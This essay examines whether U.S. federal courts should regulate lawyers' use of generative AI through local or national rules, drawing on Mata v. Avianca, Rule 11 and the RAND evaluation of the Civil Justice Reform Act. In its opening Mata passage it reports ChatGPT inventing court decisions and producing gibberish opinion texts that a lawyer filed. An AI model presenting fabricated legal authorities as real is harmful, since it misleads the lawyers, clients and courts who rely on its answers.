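# Local Experiments or Uniform Rules for Overseeing AI in Professional Practice

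## Who writes the rules for federal courts, and what local variation can teach

Lawsuits in U.S. federal courts follow written rules of procedure, some of them national, some specific to one of the 94 federal districts, and some set by a single judge. Since 2023, rulemakers at each level have had to deal with lawyers filing briefs that rely on court decisions invented by generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request. Many judges and districts have responded with AI rules, which differ from court to court. The committees that draft national rules have so far adopted none. State governments are in much the same position over AI in legal services and medicine. Some lawyers and judges see this variety as a set of experiments that will show what works, while others see only more rules to find, read and follow.

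### Mata v. Avianca and Rule 11

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries to international passengers. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, practiced in state court and was not admitted to the federal one, so he wrote the reply and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. Their firm's research service gave them only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then repeatedly asked it for cases. At least six of the decisions cited in the brief did not exist.

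LoDuca read the brief for style and looked up none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, supposedly from a federal appeals court, opened with a wrongful-death claim, turned into a dispute over an overbooked flight and stopped without a conclusion. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, 2023, nearly three months after the filing. On June 22 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

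Castel had no AI rule to apply and did not ask for one. He wrote that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". Much of what he punished was the lawyers' bluffing, and he wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. Other judges still had to decide whether new rules on lawyers' use of AI were needed and, if so, who should write them.

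Castel relied mainly on an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a paper presented to a federal court, files it or later argues from it certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. They must first have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty binds people who represent themselves as well as attorneys, but it does not extend to discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange documents and testimony. A fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, quotation or statute that does not exist, plainly fails this standard whatever tool produced it, since an invented opinion is not existing law. Richmond (2025) observed in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

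Rule 11 also has a gap that matters for AI. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, an unreasonable filing is enough for a penalty, but the filer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct it. If the judge acts alone, there is no grace period, but in the Second Circuit, the appeals region that includes New York, the judge must find subjective bad faith, roughly a knowing falsehood or a deliberate refusal to check. Castel found it in both LoDuca, who had signed without any inquiry, and Schwartz, who had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. "Poor and sloppy research", Castel added, would merely have been unreasonable. So a New York lawyer who checks most citations, misses one fake and withdraws it on being caught may well face no Rule 11 penalty by either route. Anyone who thinks Rule 11 is enough has to accept that result or count on professional discipline and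 embarrassment to deter such mistakes.

### Three layers of rules

The national rules, known as the Federal Rules, cover evidence and civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy procedure. Advisory committees of judges, lawyers and professors draft them. According to J. Campbell Barker, a federal district judge in Texas, a committee discusses a proposal at a public meeting, publishes a draft, and then takes comments and holds hearings over six months. The proposal must then win approval first from a standing committee, next from the Judicial Conference (the governing body of the federal judiciary) and finally from the Supreme Court. Congress then has a fixed period in which to block it.

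Amending the federal rules is slow. For one recent batch of amendments, the final step alone took seven months. The Supreme Court sent them to Congress on April 23, 2025, and they took effect on December 1 after Congress took no action, according to the Northern District of Texas's notice to its lawyers, *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure*. A large project also leaves a rules committee little time for others. The judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, lists a new Rule 16.1 in the same batch. The rule covers multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles related suits from many districts. *Local Rules* (Clopton and Levy, 2025) notes that this subject had dominated the civil committee's agenda for several years.

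Under Rule 83 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a district court makes local rules by a majority vote of its judges, after public notice and an opportunity for comment. A local rule binds everyone who litigates in the district. It must be consistent with the Federal Rules but not duplicate them, and the circuit's judicial council can abrogate it. According to a history published by U.S. Courts, a 1985 change opened local rulemaking to the public. Around the same time, the Judicial Conference set up the Local Rules Project to review the districts' rules. Of the 5,032 local provisions the project analyzed, 809 possibly repeated federal law and 837 possibly contradicted it.

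The last layer is the standing order, one judge's instruction for all cases before that judge. The judge can issue it without publishing a draft, inviting comments or getting a council's review. Macfarlane (2014), in *A New Approach to Local Rules*, argued that local rules made without the participation of the people affected are unfair in both procedure and substance. If that is right, standing orders deserve even more suspicion, because usually nobody outside the judge's chambers takes part in writing them.

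Barker surveyed the court web pages of all 603 active district judges in February 2023, just before the *Mata* filing and the first AI orders, and found that 434 of them (72 percent) had at least one standing order. In busy courts, where the weighted caseload exceeded 430 filings per judge, 85 percent of judges had one, compared with 61 percent elsewhere. Most orders dealt with routine matters such as paper copies and whom to telephone, but about half of the judges who had orders also regulated the format or length of motions. Barker roughly estimates that lawyers face a judge-specific formatting requirement for about one in three federal motions.

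Judges' standing orders on AI are hard to enforce and even harder to study. Under Rule 83, a judge may not penalize anyone for breaching a requirement found only in a standing order unless that person had actual notice of it in the particular case, and posting the order online is not enough. A lawyer who overlooks an AI order on a judge's web page therefore has a defense, but not against Rule 11 sanctions if the brief cites a fake case. Barker found no court with a complete archive of its judges' expired orders, and only one with a local rule for periodically reviewing current orders. Two-thirds of the courts whose judges used standing orders did not mention them in their guidance for self-represented litigants.

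### Experiment, uniformity or neither

Those who want districts to experiment with their own rules on AI in court filings argue that a bad national rule would stay in force everywhere for years, because an amendment takes years to make and as long to undo. One judge told Clopton and Levy that courts should try an idea locally "before we bake something into a national rule", and a magistrate judge called local rules "a laboratory for new ideas". Some also resent central direction. The chair of one local rules committee disliked the prospect of "some committee in Washington" setting deadlines for judges in their own courtrooms. Another judge in the same role asked whose rule would govern if the country had to pick one, and suspected that the large national law firms would get their choice.

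Advocates of a single rule first argue that local variation burdens lawyers who practice in more than one place. "There is a tax on national practitioners", said an interviewee with national rulemaking experience. A former rulemaker remarked that repeatedly letting a thousand flowers bloom leaves you with "acres of flowers". The complaint dates back to at least 1964, when, as Barker recalls, a federal appeals court described one district's local rules as "a series of traps" for lawyers from elsewhere. Chemerinsky and Friedman (1995), in *The Fragmentation of Federal Rules*, objected that local rules often disrupt national uniformity, though that is not their professed purpose.

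Both sides were discussing local rules in general, and they may see AI differently. Clopton and Levy themselves mention AI as a topic that may not be ripe for a national rule yet.

Others would add no new rules. Castel's remark about existing rules points this way, though he did not discuss whether courts need new ones. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown argued for this position directly in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). They wrote that lawyers are already responsible for whatever they file, and that many separate orders would confuse people, including those who cannot afford a lawyer, and discourage them from using helpful tools.

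This debate rests on two disagreements of fact. One is why fabricated citations get filed. If lawyers sign without thinking, as Richmond believes they often do, they may sign an AI certificate the same way, and a new rule would accomplish nothing. But a specific warning about invented cases might work on lawyers who no longer notice their general duty of inquiry. Settling the question takes evidence, which differences between courts might provide.

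The other question is whether districts differ in ways that matter for AI. Clopton and Levy's interviewees described real local differences. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, moved its filing deadline from midnight to 5 p.m. and urged the same change nationally. A judge pointed out that the Ninth Circuit covers five time zones, and the idea went no further. Differences like this don't seem to matter for fake citations, which do the same damage in Alaska as in Manhattan. The makeup of the local bar may be an exception. One circuit gave up on requiring hyperlinks in briefs because its solo practitioners could not manage them, and Schwartz used ChatGPT partly because his firm had a limited research subscription. Still, the argument from local needs looks weak for AI. The case for letting districts set their own rules rests mostly on what others might learn from them.

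### Laboratories and free riders

Judges who call local rules laboratories are borrowing from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that barred anyone from entering the ice business without a state certificate that the area needed another supplier. Brandeis wrote that a single state may "serve as a laboratory; and try novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country. He argued that the Court should not forbid such an experiment, but he did not explain why a state would volunteer to run one or how other states would learn the result.

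Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, took up the first of those omissions in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A state that tries a new policy bears the losses if it fails, but every other state can copy it without taking the risk if it succeeds. Each government therefore does best by waiting for another to go first, and politicians who want to stay in office have a further reason to avoid gambles. A federation will then run fewer experiments than its citizens would want, even though it has many places to run them.

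Later work has qualified this idea without rejecting it. Craig Volden, in *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), studied the children's health insurance programs that states designed in the late 1990s and found that states tended to copy those that had succeeded in covering poor children. So governments do learn from each other, at least where they share a measure of success, as they did for insurance coverage. Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), built a model in which districts choose what to try as well as whether to try it. Left alone, the districts discourage free riders by picking policies too different from one another to be worth copying, so little information spreads. The remedy in the model is to let districts experiment first and have the center impose one policy afterward, which makes the districts compete to set the national standard.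 Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken, in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2022), doubted that governments do most of the work of drafting policies and spreading them between states. They credited networks of interest groups, activists and funders instead.

Rose-Ackerman's worry about too few experiments has limited force in the federal courts. District judges have life tenure and face no elections, and when a standing order turns out badly, lawyers and their clients bear most of the consequences. Barker's 72 percent does not suggest a shortage of experiments either. But the same incentive problem does apply to measuring results. Counting fabricated citations before and after a new rule, and writing up the count, takes staff time in one district and mostly helps the other 93, so no judge has much reason to do it. The federal courts will therefore probably produce many rules but little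 evidence of how well they work.

### What rulemakers told Clopton and Levy

That is roughly what Zachary Clopton and Marin Levy found. They reviewed thousands of local rules from the 94 districts and 13 courts of appeals, and in 2024 they interviewed more than fifty people about what such rules are for. They began with the chairs and reporters of the national committees, nearly all the judges on the civil and appellate committees, and members of selected local committees. They then asked each person whom else to talk to. They sent questions in advance and promised anonymity, and most interviews took place by video and lasted about half an hour.

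This is the largest interview study of local rules, but its sample leans heavily toward people who make rules. They probably view rulemaking more favorably than a solo lawyer who has to comply with the rules, so their doubts about it are stronger evidence than their praise.

Both local and national rulemakers commonly named experimentation as a purpose of local rules, along with meeting local needs, making individual judges' practices more consistent and, occasionally, attracting or repelling certain kinds of case. Successful experiments included the local practice of calling the judge before filing a discovery motion, which later became part of a national rule. In another case, one district's bad experience with a local rule persuaded the national committee not to recommend a version of it.

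Yet Clopton and Levy repeatedly heard that nobody reviews these experiments systematically. The judge who spoke of the danger of baking in untested rules also called the local trials "unregulated" and "not peer reviewed". The national committees do ask around once they take up a subject, but otherwise no one routinely monitors what the districts are doing. Some local rulemakers learned of other districts' work through informal networks, sometimes through friends. The national committees once considered a rule that would have expressly permitted experiments, but it failed. Clopton and Levy would like the committees to reconsider it and add consistent reporting of results, and they name AI among the new problems on which courts could easily share information.

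The paper agrees with critics that local variation burdens practitioners, especially those who do not know the local court. A large firm can pay for local knowledge, but a small firm whose client is sued two states away often cannot. Interviews can show that experienced people believe this, but they cannot measure the burden in hours or dollars, and the paper does not claim that they do.

Clopton and Levy think it would backfire if national rulemakers cleared the local rules away, and their best evidence is a district in Georgia. The Middle District of Georgia once had a single local rule, which made it a favorite of the Local Rules Project. But two of its judges also had a document of "procedures and policies" that required lawyers to consult the judge before moving for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. Since the document was not formally a local rule, it never went to the circuit's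 judicial council. The appeals court learned of it when a party who had lost the chance to make such a motion appealed, and in 1992 the appellate judges said they were "greatly disturbed".

If local rules are suppressed, judges who want a procedure will still impose it through orders and habits that outsiders cannot easily see. A ban on local AI rules, with nothing in their place, would therefore probably produce more standing orders. A national rule on AI would do better, since standing orders must be consistent with the Federal Rules, but judges could still add requirements on matters it left open.

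### When variation yields evidence

Evidence about a rule's effects is usable if it is sound enough, and reported well enough, for another rulemaker to act on. Differences between courts produce such evidence only if five conditions hold.

1. **The rules differ in known ways from known dates.** Suppose one district requires lawyers to disclose AI use and its neighbor does not. A researcher has to know the exact wording in each place and the day it took effect. With local rules this is usually possible. With standing orders it often is not, because judges revise or withdraw them and, as Barker found, courts do not keep complete archives of the old versions.

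2. **Courts measure outcomes alike everywhere.** A judge who demands disclosure will probably also read filings more suspiciously, and so catch more fabricated citations than a colleague who never looks. On raw counts the stricter judge's courtroom then appears to have the bigger problem. Volden's states could learn from one another partly because insurance coverage meant the same thing in each of them.

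3. **There is a fair comparison.** This means a comparison district, one without the tested rule, that shows what would have happened anyway. Courts tend to adopt rules after an embarrassment, when things may have been about to improve regardless, and the software keeps changing in the meantime. Lawyers also move. The Central District of California once gave plaintiffs only 90 days to ask for class-action status, and a judge told Clopton and Levy that for a time the Northern District had a disproportionate share of class actions because lawyers were avoiding the Central one. A simple comparison of the two districts in those years would have measured the flight of cases along with the effect of the rule.

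4. **Someone reports the results.** That includes the dull ones and the failures. A judge who quietly drops an order after a year may have learned that it was useless, and no one else will know.

5. **Someone with power to act reads them.** For a national rule that means the advisory committees. For a local one it means the judges of other districts.

Research has informed a revision of Rule 11 before. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, studied how the rule was working and gave its final report to the national civil committee in time for a meeting in May 1991. According to the Center's *Directions* (1991), the committee weighed the findings together with testimony and written comments, drafted a revised rule and scheduled public hearings on it. The revision took effect in December 1993 and introduced the 21-day grace period that now protects careless filers.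 Because Rule 11 was a national rule, the Center could not compare districts with and without it, but it did have a committee waiting for its findings.

A rule also imposes a compliance burden, meaning the time, money and risk of error involved in following it. Lawyers and self-represented litigants bear this burden as soon as the rule takes effect, whether or not anyone tracks the results. If the five conditions are not met, they bear it even though no experiment takes place.

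## The Civil Justice Reform Act trial of 1990 to 1997

In the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, Congress ordered an experiment in local procedure and wrote several of those conditions into the statute. Every federal district had to look for ways to resolve civil cases faster and more cheaply. Ten districts had to adopt a fixed list of methods, and independent researchers had to compare them with ten districts that could ignore the list. The list changed very little, but the researchers had collected enough detail about individual cases to estimate which of the judges' practices shortened lawsuits and which made them more expensive.

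### What Congress ordered

In the late 1980s, several groups were pressing for reform of the federal courts, which they thought were too slow and costly. At Senator Joseph Biden's initiative, the Brookings Institution convened a task force whose proposals led to the Act (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?*, 1996). The task force included four former federal district judges but no sitting judge. Its premise was also open to doubt. In *The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 Final Report* (1997), the Judicial Conference of the United States cited research, published just before Congress acted, which found that federal cases took about as long in 1986 as in 1971.

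Within 90 days of the Act, the chief judge of each district had to appoint an advisory group of lawyers and other representatives of litigants. The group studied the district's caseload, looked for the causes of cost and delay, and recommended remedies, which the judges could accept or reject. By March 1991 more than 1,700 people were serving on these groups. Every district had to adopt a plan by December 1993.

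Ten pilot districts had less time and less choice. They had to have their plans in place by January 1992 and to build them on six principles:

- Match the amount of management to the needs of each case.
- Have a judge take control early, with a firm trial date and limits on discovery.
- Monitor complex cases closely.
- Encourage lawyers to exchange information voluntarily.
- Refuse to hear a discovery motion unless the lawyer certifies a good-faith effort to settle the point first.
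- Refer suitable cases to mediation or another alternative to trial.

The Act also named six techniques that all 94 districts had to consider but did not have to adopt. One was a joint discovery plan from the lawyers on both sides. Another was early neutral evaluation, in which an outside lawyer gives the parties an opinion on the likely outcome at trial.

### How RAND measured the results

The Act called for an independent evaluator, and in May 1992 the courts' administrative office hired RAND, a nonprofit research institute. The Judicial Conference picked the districts, and none could volunteer or refuse. Volunteers would probably have been courts already keen on active management, so their enthusiasm might have explained any gain.

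The pilot districts were the Southern Districts of California, New York and Texas, the Western Districts of Oklahoma and Tennessee, the Eastern Districts of Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the Northern District of Georgia, and the districts of Delaware and Utah. The comparison districts were Arizona, Maryland, the Central District of California, the Northern Districts of Florida, Illinois and Indiana, the Eastern and Western Districts of Kentucky, the Eastern District of New York and the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Castel later heard *Mata* in Manhattan, in one of the pilot districts. The twenty districts had about a third of all federal judges and filings. They were not assigned to the two groups at random, but RAND checked by several methods that the groups were alike.

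RAND drew a random sample of more than 12,000 cases and followed them from filing to termination. Of the cases it studied most intensively, half had closed before the Act and half were filed in 1992 and 1993, so the analysts could compare each pilot district with its own past and with districts outside the pilot. They read dockets and local plans, interviewed hundreds of people, and asked judges to keep time sheets on the sampled cases. They also received survey responses from about 10,000 lawyers, about 5,000 litigants, and judges in about 3,000 cases.

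These data are weakest on clients. In *Discovery Management*, a follow-up on the cases filed after the Act, Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues (1998) reported response rates of 67 percent for judges, 47 percent for lawyers and 13 percent for litigants. They doubted that so few litigants could represent the rest and did not analyze the time litigants had spent.

The main outcomes were time from filing to disposition, cost, satisfaction, and views of whether the court had handled the case fairly. The statistical analysis measured cost in lawyers' working hours rather than dollars, because an hour is the same unit in New York and Oklahoma, and for lawyers who bill by the hour and those who take a share of the winnings. Lawyers reported their own hours, so these figures are less reliable than docket dates. RAND still trusted them more than it trusted lawyers' opinions on whether a procedure had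 saved time, and warned that opinion surveys tend to lean positive.

RAND used multivariate statistics to estimate the effect of case management with other factors held equal. Suppose one judge sets a trial date in the third month and another waits a year. A raw comparison of their cases would be misleading if the first judge happened to get simpler disputes. The analysis instead compares cases similar in complexity, stakes and other recorded features, and attributes the remaining difference to the early date. It cannot correct for features that nobody recorded.

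RAND also restricted the analysis to general civil litigation, leaving out cases that courts hardly manage, such as prisoner petitions and Social Security appeals. The median lawyer spent about ten hours on such a case, compared with 50 on a general civil case. Prisoners usually sue without a lawyer, so the evaluation provides little evidence about how procedural rules affect many self-represented litigants.

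### Why the package did little

The pilots did not differ significantly from the comparison districts in median case length, lawyers' hours, satisfaction or perceived fairness. According to their time sheets, judges spent on average as much time on each civil case after the Act as before, and they overwhelmingly told RAND that they managed cases no differently.

Many judges were already doing what the Act asked. In the twenty districts, 58 percent of general civil cases received early management before the Act, and 65 percent did afterward. Congress had worded the principles loosely so that districts could experiment, and many judges read them as describing what they already did. Some also resented the Act as an attempt by Congress to tell them how to do their jobs. The Act did not force districts to carry out the plans they had adopted.

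The attempt to sort cases into tracks shows that courts can adopt a rule on paper and rarely apply it. In a track system, the court assigns each new case to a category such as expedited, standard or complex, and each category has its own timetable. None of the ten pilot districts used tracks for general civil cases before the Act. Six then wrote tracks into their plans, but only one used them for a substantial number of cases. The other five continued to let each judge tailor the schedule. Judges preferred that, and court staff found it hard to tell from the first filings which track a case belonged on. A comparison of the written plans alone would therefore have greatly overstated the difference between the six districts with tracks and the four without.

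The *Assessment of the District of Utah Civil Justice Reform Act Plan* (1994), by the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, describes how little one pilot changed. The court's twelve-member advisory group delivered an 83-page report in December 1991 and never met again. The chief judge drafted a plan that required no change in four of the six areas. The court sent the group's ideas on discovery to its local rules committee, which held most of them back, partly because national amendments were coming and lawyers would have had to learn two sets of changes close together.

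The modest local changes that survived took effect in March 1993, more than a year after the pilot's deadline. Ten months later the court adopted the national amendments, which overrode the local changes wherever the two conflicted. The court concluded that ten months was too short to yield reliable data. The clerk sent its written annual assessment to Washington, describing it as the "first and, in all likelihood, last." The court did start a mediation and arbitration program, which took about 5 percent of eligible cases and resolved about 70 percent of those. Utah's state courts drew on that program when planning their own.

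### What differences between judges revealed

RAND recorded what the judge did in each case and when, as well as which district the case came from. The analysts could have concluded only that the package failed if they had known just the district. Because judges differed widely, even within the same district, the analysts could also estimate the effects of particular practices, whether or not the Act had prompted them. The estimates below for early management and shorter discovery apply to cases that lasted more than nine months.

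| Practice | Time to disposition | Lawyers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge begins managing within six months of filing | 1.5 to 2 months shorter | About 20 more |
| District's typical discovery deadline cut from six months to four | 1.5 months shorter | About 17 fewer |
| Parties attend settlement conferences or are available by phone | Shorter | No significant change |
| Joint discovery plan from both sides | No consistent change | No significant change |
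| Compulsory early disclosure of information | No significant change | No significant change |
| Magistrate judge instead of district judge before trial | No significant change | No significant change |

Within early management, setting the trial date early had the largest effect, cutting another 1.5 to 2 months off the median. None of this changed lawyers' satisfaction or their sense of fairness, though lawyers were noticeably happier when a magistrate judge, a junior judge who assists the district judges, handled the pretrial stage. RAND guessed this was because magistrate judges were easier to reach.

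The rise in lawyers' hours contradicted a common assumption among the reformers that shorter cases cost less. Lawyers under early management did much the same work over a shorter period, and they also attended more meetings and filed more documents with the court. Once a judge set a deadline for discovery, many lawyers felt they had to begin it, even in cases that might have settled without any.

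The size of early management's effect on lawyers' hours is less certain than its direction. In Kakalik and colleagues' summary, the median lawyer worked 95 hours in cases with early management and 60 in the others, a gap of 35 hours. Litigants' median costs were $12,000 with early management and $9,000 without it. The table's estimate, which the Judicial Conference took from RAND's full report, is 20 additional hours. The estimates most likely differ because judges step in early when a case looks difficult, so part of the raw gap reflects the cases rather than the management.

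Shorter discovery offset most of the added work. RAND estimated that a judge who managed early, set an early trial date and shortened discovery could cut four to five months from a case, about 30 percent of the median, at no significant net cost. An older Federal Judicial Center study of 3,000 cases that ended in 1975 also found that tighter time limits sped cases up, but the lawyers in those cases did more discovery.

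RAND described its estimates as an upper bound. Judges who set early trial dates may choose suitable cases, so requiring every judge to do so in every case could achieve less. The Judicial Conference added that the study could show correlation but not cause. The discovery estimate is also limited because it compares typical deadlines in whole districts, which gives it only twenty districts to compare despite the thousands of cases included.

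All twenty districts already required each side's lawyer at pretrial conferences to have authority to bind the client, so RAND could not show whether that requirement helped. All but one already had a rule about certifying good-faith efforts before a discovery motion, a requirement similar in form to the certificates that some judges now want from lawyers who use AI. The main evaluation could not measure five of the Act's twelve principles and techniques, either because practice was uniform or because too few courts had really tried them. Any uniform national rule, including Rule 11, also prevents this kind of measurement unless its drafters arrange a comparison first.

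RAND thought only one part of the Act had worked, and that part had no comparison group either. It required courts to publish, twice a year, a list of each judge's oldest cases and long-pending motions. By the Judicial Conference's count, the number of civil cases more than three years old fell from 25,672 in 1990 to 13,538 in 1995, while the total number of pending cases rose. RAND reported a smaller drop, about 25 percent. Publicity is a plausible cause, since judges don't want to head such a list. But every district began publishing at the same time, so some other nationwide cause might explain the decline.

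### Mediation and the demonstration districts

RAND studied mediation separately in *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation* (1996). Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues examined six programs and found no significant effect on time, cost, or lawyers' satisfaction and views of fairness. The one significant result was that cases sent to these programs more often ended with a payment, roughly as one would expect of a process designed to produce settlements. The programs cost the courts $130 to $490 per case. Lawyers and litigants still liked them, though many lawyers thought the sessions came before the parties were ready to settle.

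The Federal Judicial Center reached a more favorable result in a parallel study. Congress had named five demonstration districts, separate from the pilots, to try tracks or alternatives to trial. In the three that tried alternatives, most lawyers who answered a survey believed the procedures had cut costs. Their answers are weaker evidence than RAND's measurements, because they are the sort of opinion that RAND distrusted and because the demonstration courts had chosen to take part, often with programs already running.

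One demonstration court, the Western District of Missouri, had better evidence. It compared experimental and control groups, and cases in one experimental group ended 2.7 months sooner. *Demonstrating the Possibilities of Providing Mediation Early and by Court Staff*, by a Federal Judicial Center researcher, describes how the court's own staff mediated early in the case. The result is compatible with RAND's findings because RAND tested six other programs, and a well-run early program in Missouri could have worked where those did not. The Judicial Conference thought the result deserved further attention, but would not base a national requirement on it while RAND's findings pointed the other way.

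### What the Judicial Conference did

RAND finished its study in September 1996, and the Conference sent its final report to Congress in May 1997, well past the original deadline of December 1995. The Act required the Conference to decide whether other districts should have to adopt the six principles as a package. It decided against this, mainly because RAND had found so little effect.

The Judicial Conference wanted to keep the advisory groups and asked Congress to pay for them. It planned to go on publishing the lists of old cases after the Act expired, and it left each district to choose between tracks and judges' discretion. Early trial dates and shorter discovery had the best evidence behind them, and the Conference asked its rules committees to consider requiring a judge to set a trial date in every case and setting a national limit on the time for discovery. It opposed a single deadline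 for holding trials, such as the 18 months mentioned in the Act, arguing that a standard limit might slow down cases that could finish sooner.

Much of this was encouragement, partly because RAND had pointed to what judges do, and the Federal Rules already allowed judges to do all of it.

The Conference also misstated one of RAND's numbers. RAND had calculated that case management accounted for about half of the differences in how long cases lasted that its statistical model could explain. For lawyers' hours, the share was only about 5 percent. The Conference instead reported that case management accounted for "only half" of the observed reductions in time, and presented this as evidence of how little courts can achieve, although RAND had called the effect on time substantial.

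### The argument over fragmentation

Some scholars of procedure objected to the Act before any results were in, because it invited each of the 94 federal districts to set its own procedures. Carl Tobias, a law professor then at the University of Montana, wrote in 1992 of the "balkanization" of federal civil procedure. Linda Mullenix, in *The Counter-Reformation in Procedural Justice* (1992), objected that Congress had taken power over procedure from the judiciary's expert committees and given much of it to local groups with little experience drafting rules. Lauren Robel expressed the concern about fragmentation in the title of her article *Fractured Procedure* (1994). Matthew Kipp and Paul Lewis, by contrast, argued in *Legislatively Directed Judicial Activism* that Congress was extending a trend that federal judges had begun largely on their own initiative.

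RAND's early findings supported the critics on one point. Dunworth and Kakalik (1994), in *Preliminary Observations on Implementation of the Pilot Program*, reported that case management already varied greatly between districts and that the pilot had increased the variation. Some districts had moved aggressively and others cautiously. The districts later became more alike on one measure, though. The typical discovery period ranged from 100 to 274 days across the study's districts in 1991, and from 83 to 217 days in 1992–93.

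Some lawyers also asked the rulemakers to restore the old balance. One submission in U.S. Courts' *Agenda Materials Discovery Symposium* (1997) proposed uniform discovery rules, with the same local latitude as before the Act "but no more". The fiercest dispute of those years was over compulsory disclosure, because the 1993 national rule let districts opt out.

Defenders of the Act argued that variation was worth its drawbacks as long as someone measured it. By the middle of the trial, Tobias himself was hopeful. In *Evaluating Federal Civil Justice Reform in Montana* (1994), he called the experimentation "unprecedented" and expected it to let Congress make an informed judgment by 1996 or 1997. RAND pointed out that for the first time every district had a standing advisory group of court users, including some nonlawyers, and many judges and lawyers said the planning had made them think harder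 about cost and delay. The Conference considered the advisory groups one of the Act's most beneficial features.

Tobias's optimism rested largely on what the districts reported about themselves. Most of the early courts had judged some of their new procedures fairly effective. The Southern District of Texas thought its special handling of bankruptcy and Social Security appeals was having "some impact", and Montana's advisory group was content with nearly everything except compulsory disclosure. Two years later RAND, using comparison districts and case records, found that the pilot program as a whole had little effect. Some of the self-reports may have been right about procedures or types of case that RAND did not test. But the courts rated their own reforms much more favorably than RAND did, and a rulemaker who relied on their reports in 1994 would have extended a package that had little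 effect.

The defenders' larger claim, that local variation would teach something, proved only half right. RAND learned mostly from differences in judges' habits, many of them older than the Act. It learned much less from the new local plans because so many of them changed nothing. The Act added the money and authority to measure variation that already existed. This supports paying for research more strongly than it supports telling every district to write its own rules.

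### How the Act fares as an experiment

Of the five conditions for usable evidence, the Act best met those on measurement and reporting. RAND measured the same outcomes in the same way in all twenty districts and reported the Act's failures as prominently as its successes. It could do both because Congress had ordered an evaluation and the courts had hired outsiders to conduct it, so no district judge had to volunteer the time.

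The trial did not cleanly separate the pilot districts from the comparison districts. The comparison districts also had to adopt plans by the end of 1993, and they could borrow from the same list. After the Act, all twenty districts adopted some form of early exchange of information. In December 1993, national amendments to the civil rules, many of them modeled on the Act's principles, took effect in both groups, subject to the opt-outs. The Judicial Conference conceded that the interplay of national and local rules had complicated the before-and-after comparison. RAND's finding of no effect therefore means that ordering ten districts to adopt the principles added little to what was happening everywhere, not that the principles are useless.

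The Act only partly met the condition that rules differ in known ways from known dates. The plans' dates were on record, but RAND could learn little from them about when, or whether, practice changed. It found out by reading the dockets, which is slow, expensive work.

The Judicial Conference based its answer to Congress on RAND's results, and the civil rules committee asked RAND to reanalyze the data when it took up discovery again. But the national rulemakers had not waited for the experiment. The 1993 amendments came almost three years before RAND finished, when the pilots had been running for less than two years.

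The total burden is harder to calculate. More than 1,700 people gave their time to advisory groups, 94 courts wrote plans, and lawyers had to learn them. RAND counted lawyers' hours but did not separate out the time spent learning an unfamiliar district's procedures, the burden that worried critics of fragmentation. The Judicial Conference acknowledged that nobody had yet studied whether the reforms fell more heavily on small firms, solo practitioners and lawyers paid only if they win. It warned that reforms that raised these lawyers' costs could reduce access to the courts for people with low incomes or small claims.

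## Discovery rules: from local practice to national rule

Lawyers estimate that discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial, accounts for about half of what clients spend on litigation. Judges and rulemakers therefore keep trying to limit discovery, often starting in one district or courtroom.

Some of these local efforts changed national law and others did not. A reduced form of early disclosure of information became a uniform national rule in 2000. Calling the judge before filing a discovery motion entered the Federal Rules in 2015 as an option. A pilot of much broader disclosure, begun in 2017, led to no amendment. In 2018 an appeals court struck down a Los Angeles deadline for class actions, which had mostly led plaintiffs to file elsewhere.

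### Disclosure with an opt-out

Until December 1993, a party in most federal courts got information only by asking for it. An amended Rule 26(a)(1) then required each side to disclose basic information early in the case without being asked: the people likely to know about the disputed facts, the relevant documents, a calculation of damages and any insurance. Each side had to disclose this information even if it hurt its own case. Likelihood of Confusion's *Civil Disclosures*, an article from about two years later, quotes Gregory Joseph, then vice chair of the American Bar Association's litigation section, who called the rule pointless and expensive and objected to having to guess what his opponent would think relevant.

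The drafters let any district opt out, partly because some districts strongly opposed disclosure and partly to learn from local practice. The civil rules committee later explained in its note to the 2000 amendment that many districts had already adopted disclosure schemes under the Civil Justice Reform Act. The committee hoped that experience with several schemes would help it refine a uniform rule and identify the kinds of case in which disclosure was useless.

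In 1997 the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center to find out how disclosure was working. Willging, Shapard and colleagues (1997) reported in *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change* that about half the courts in their sample had opted out of applying the rule district-wide. Of the lawyers they sampled, 31 percent had a case in a district that followed the national rule, 21 percent in one with a weaker local version, 26 percent in one that required no disclosure, and 22 percent in one that left the matter to each judge.

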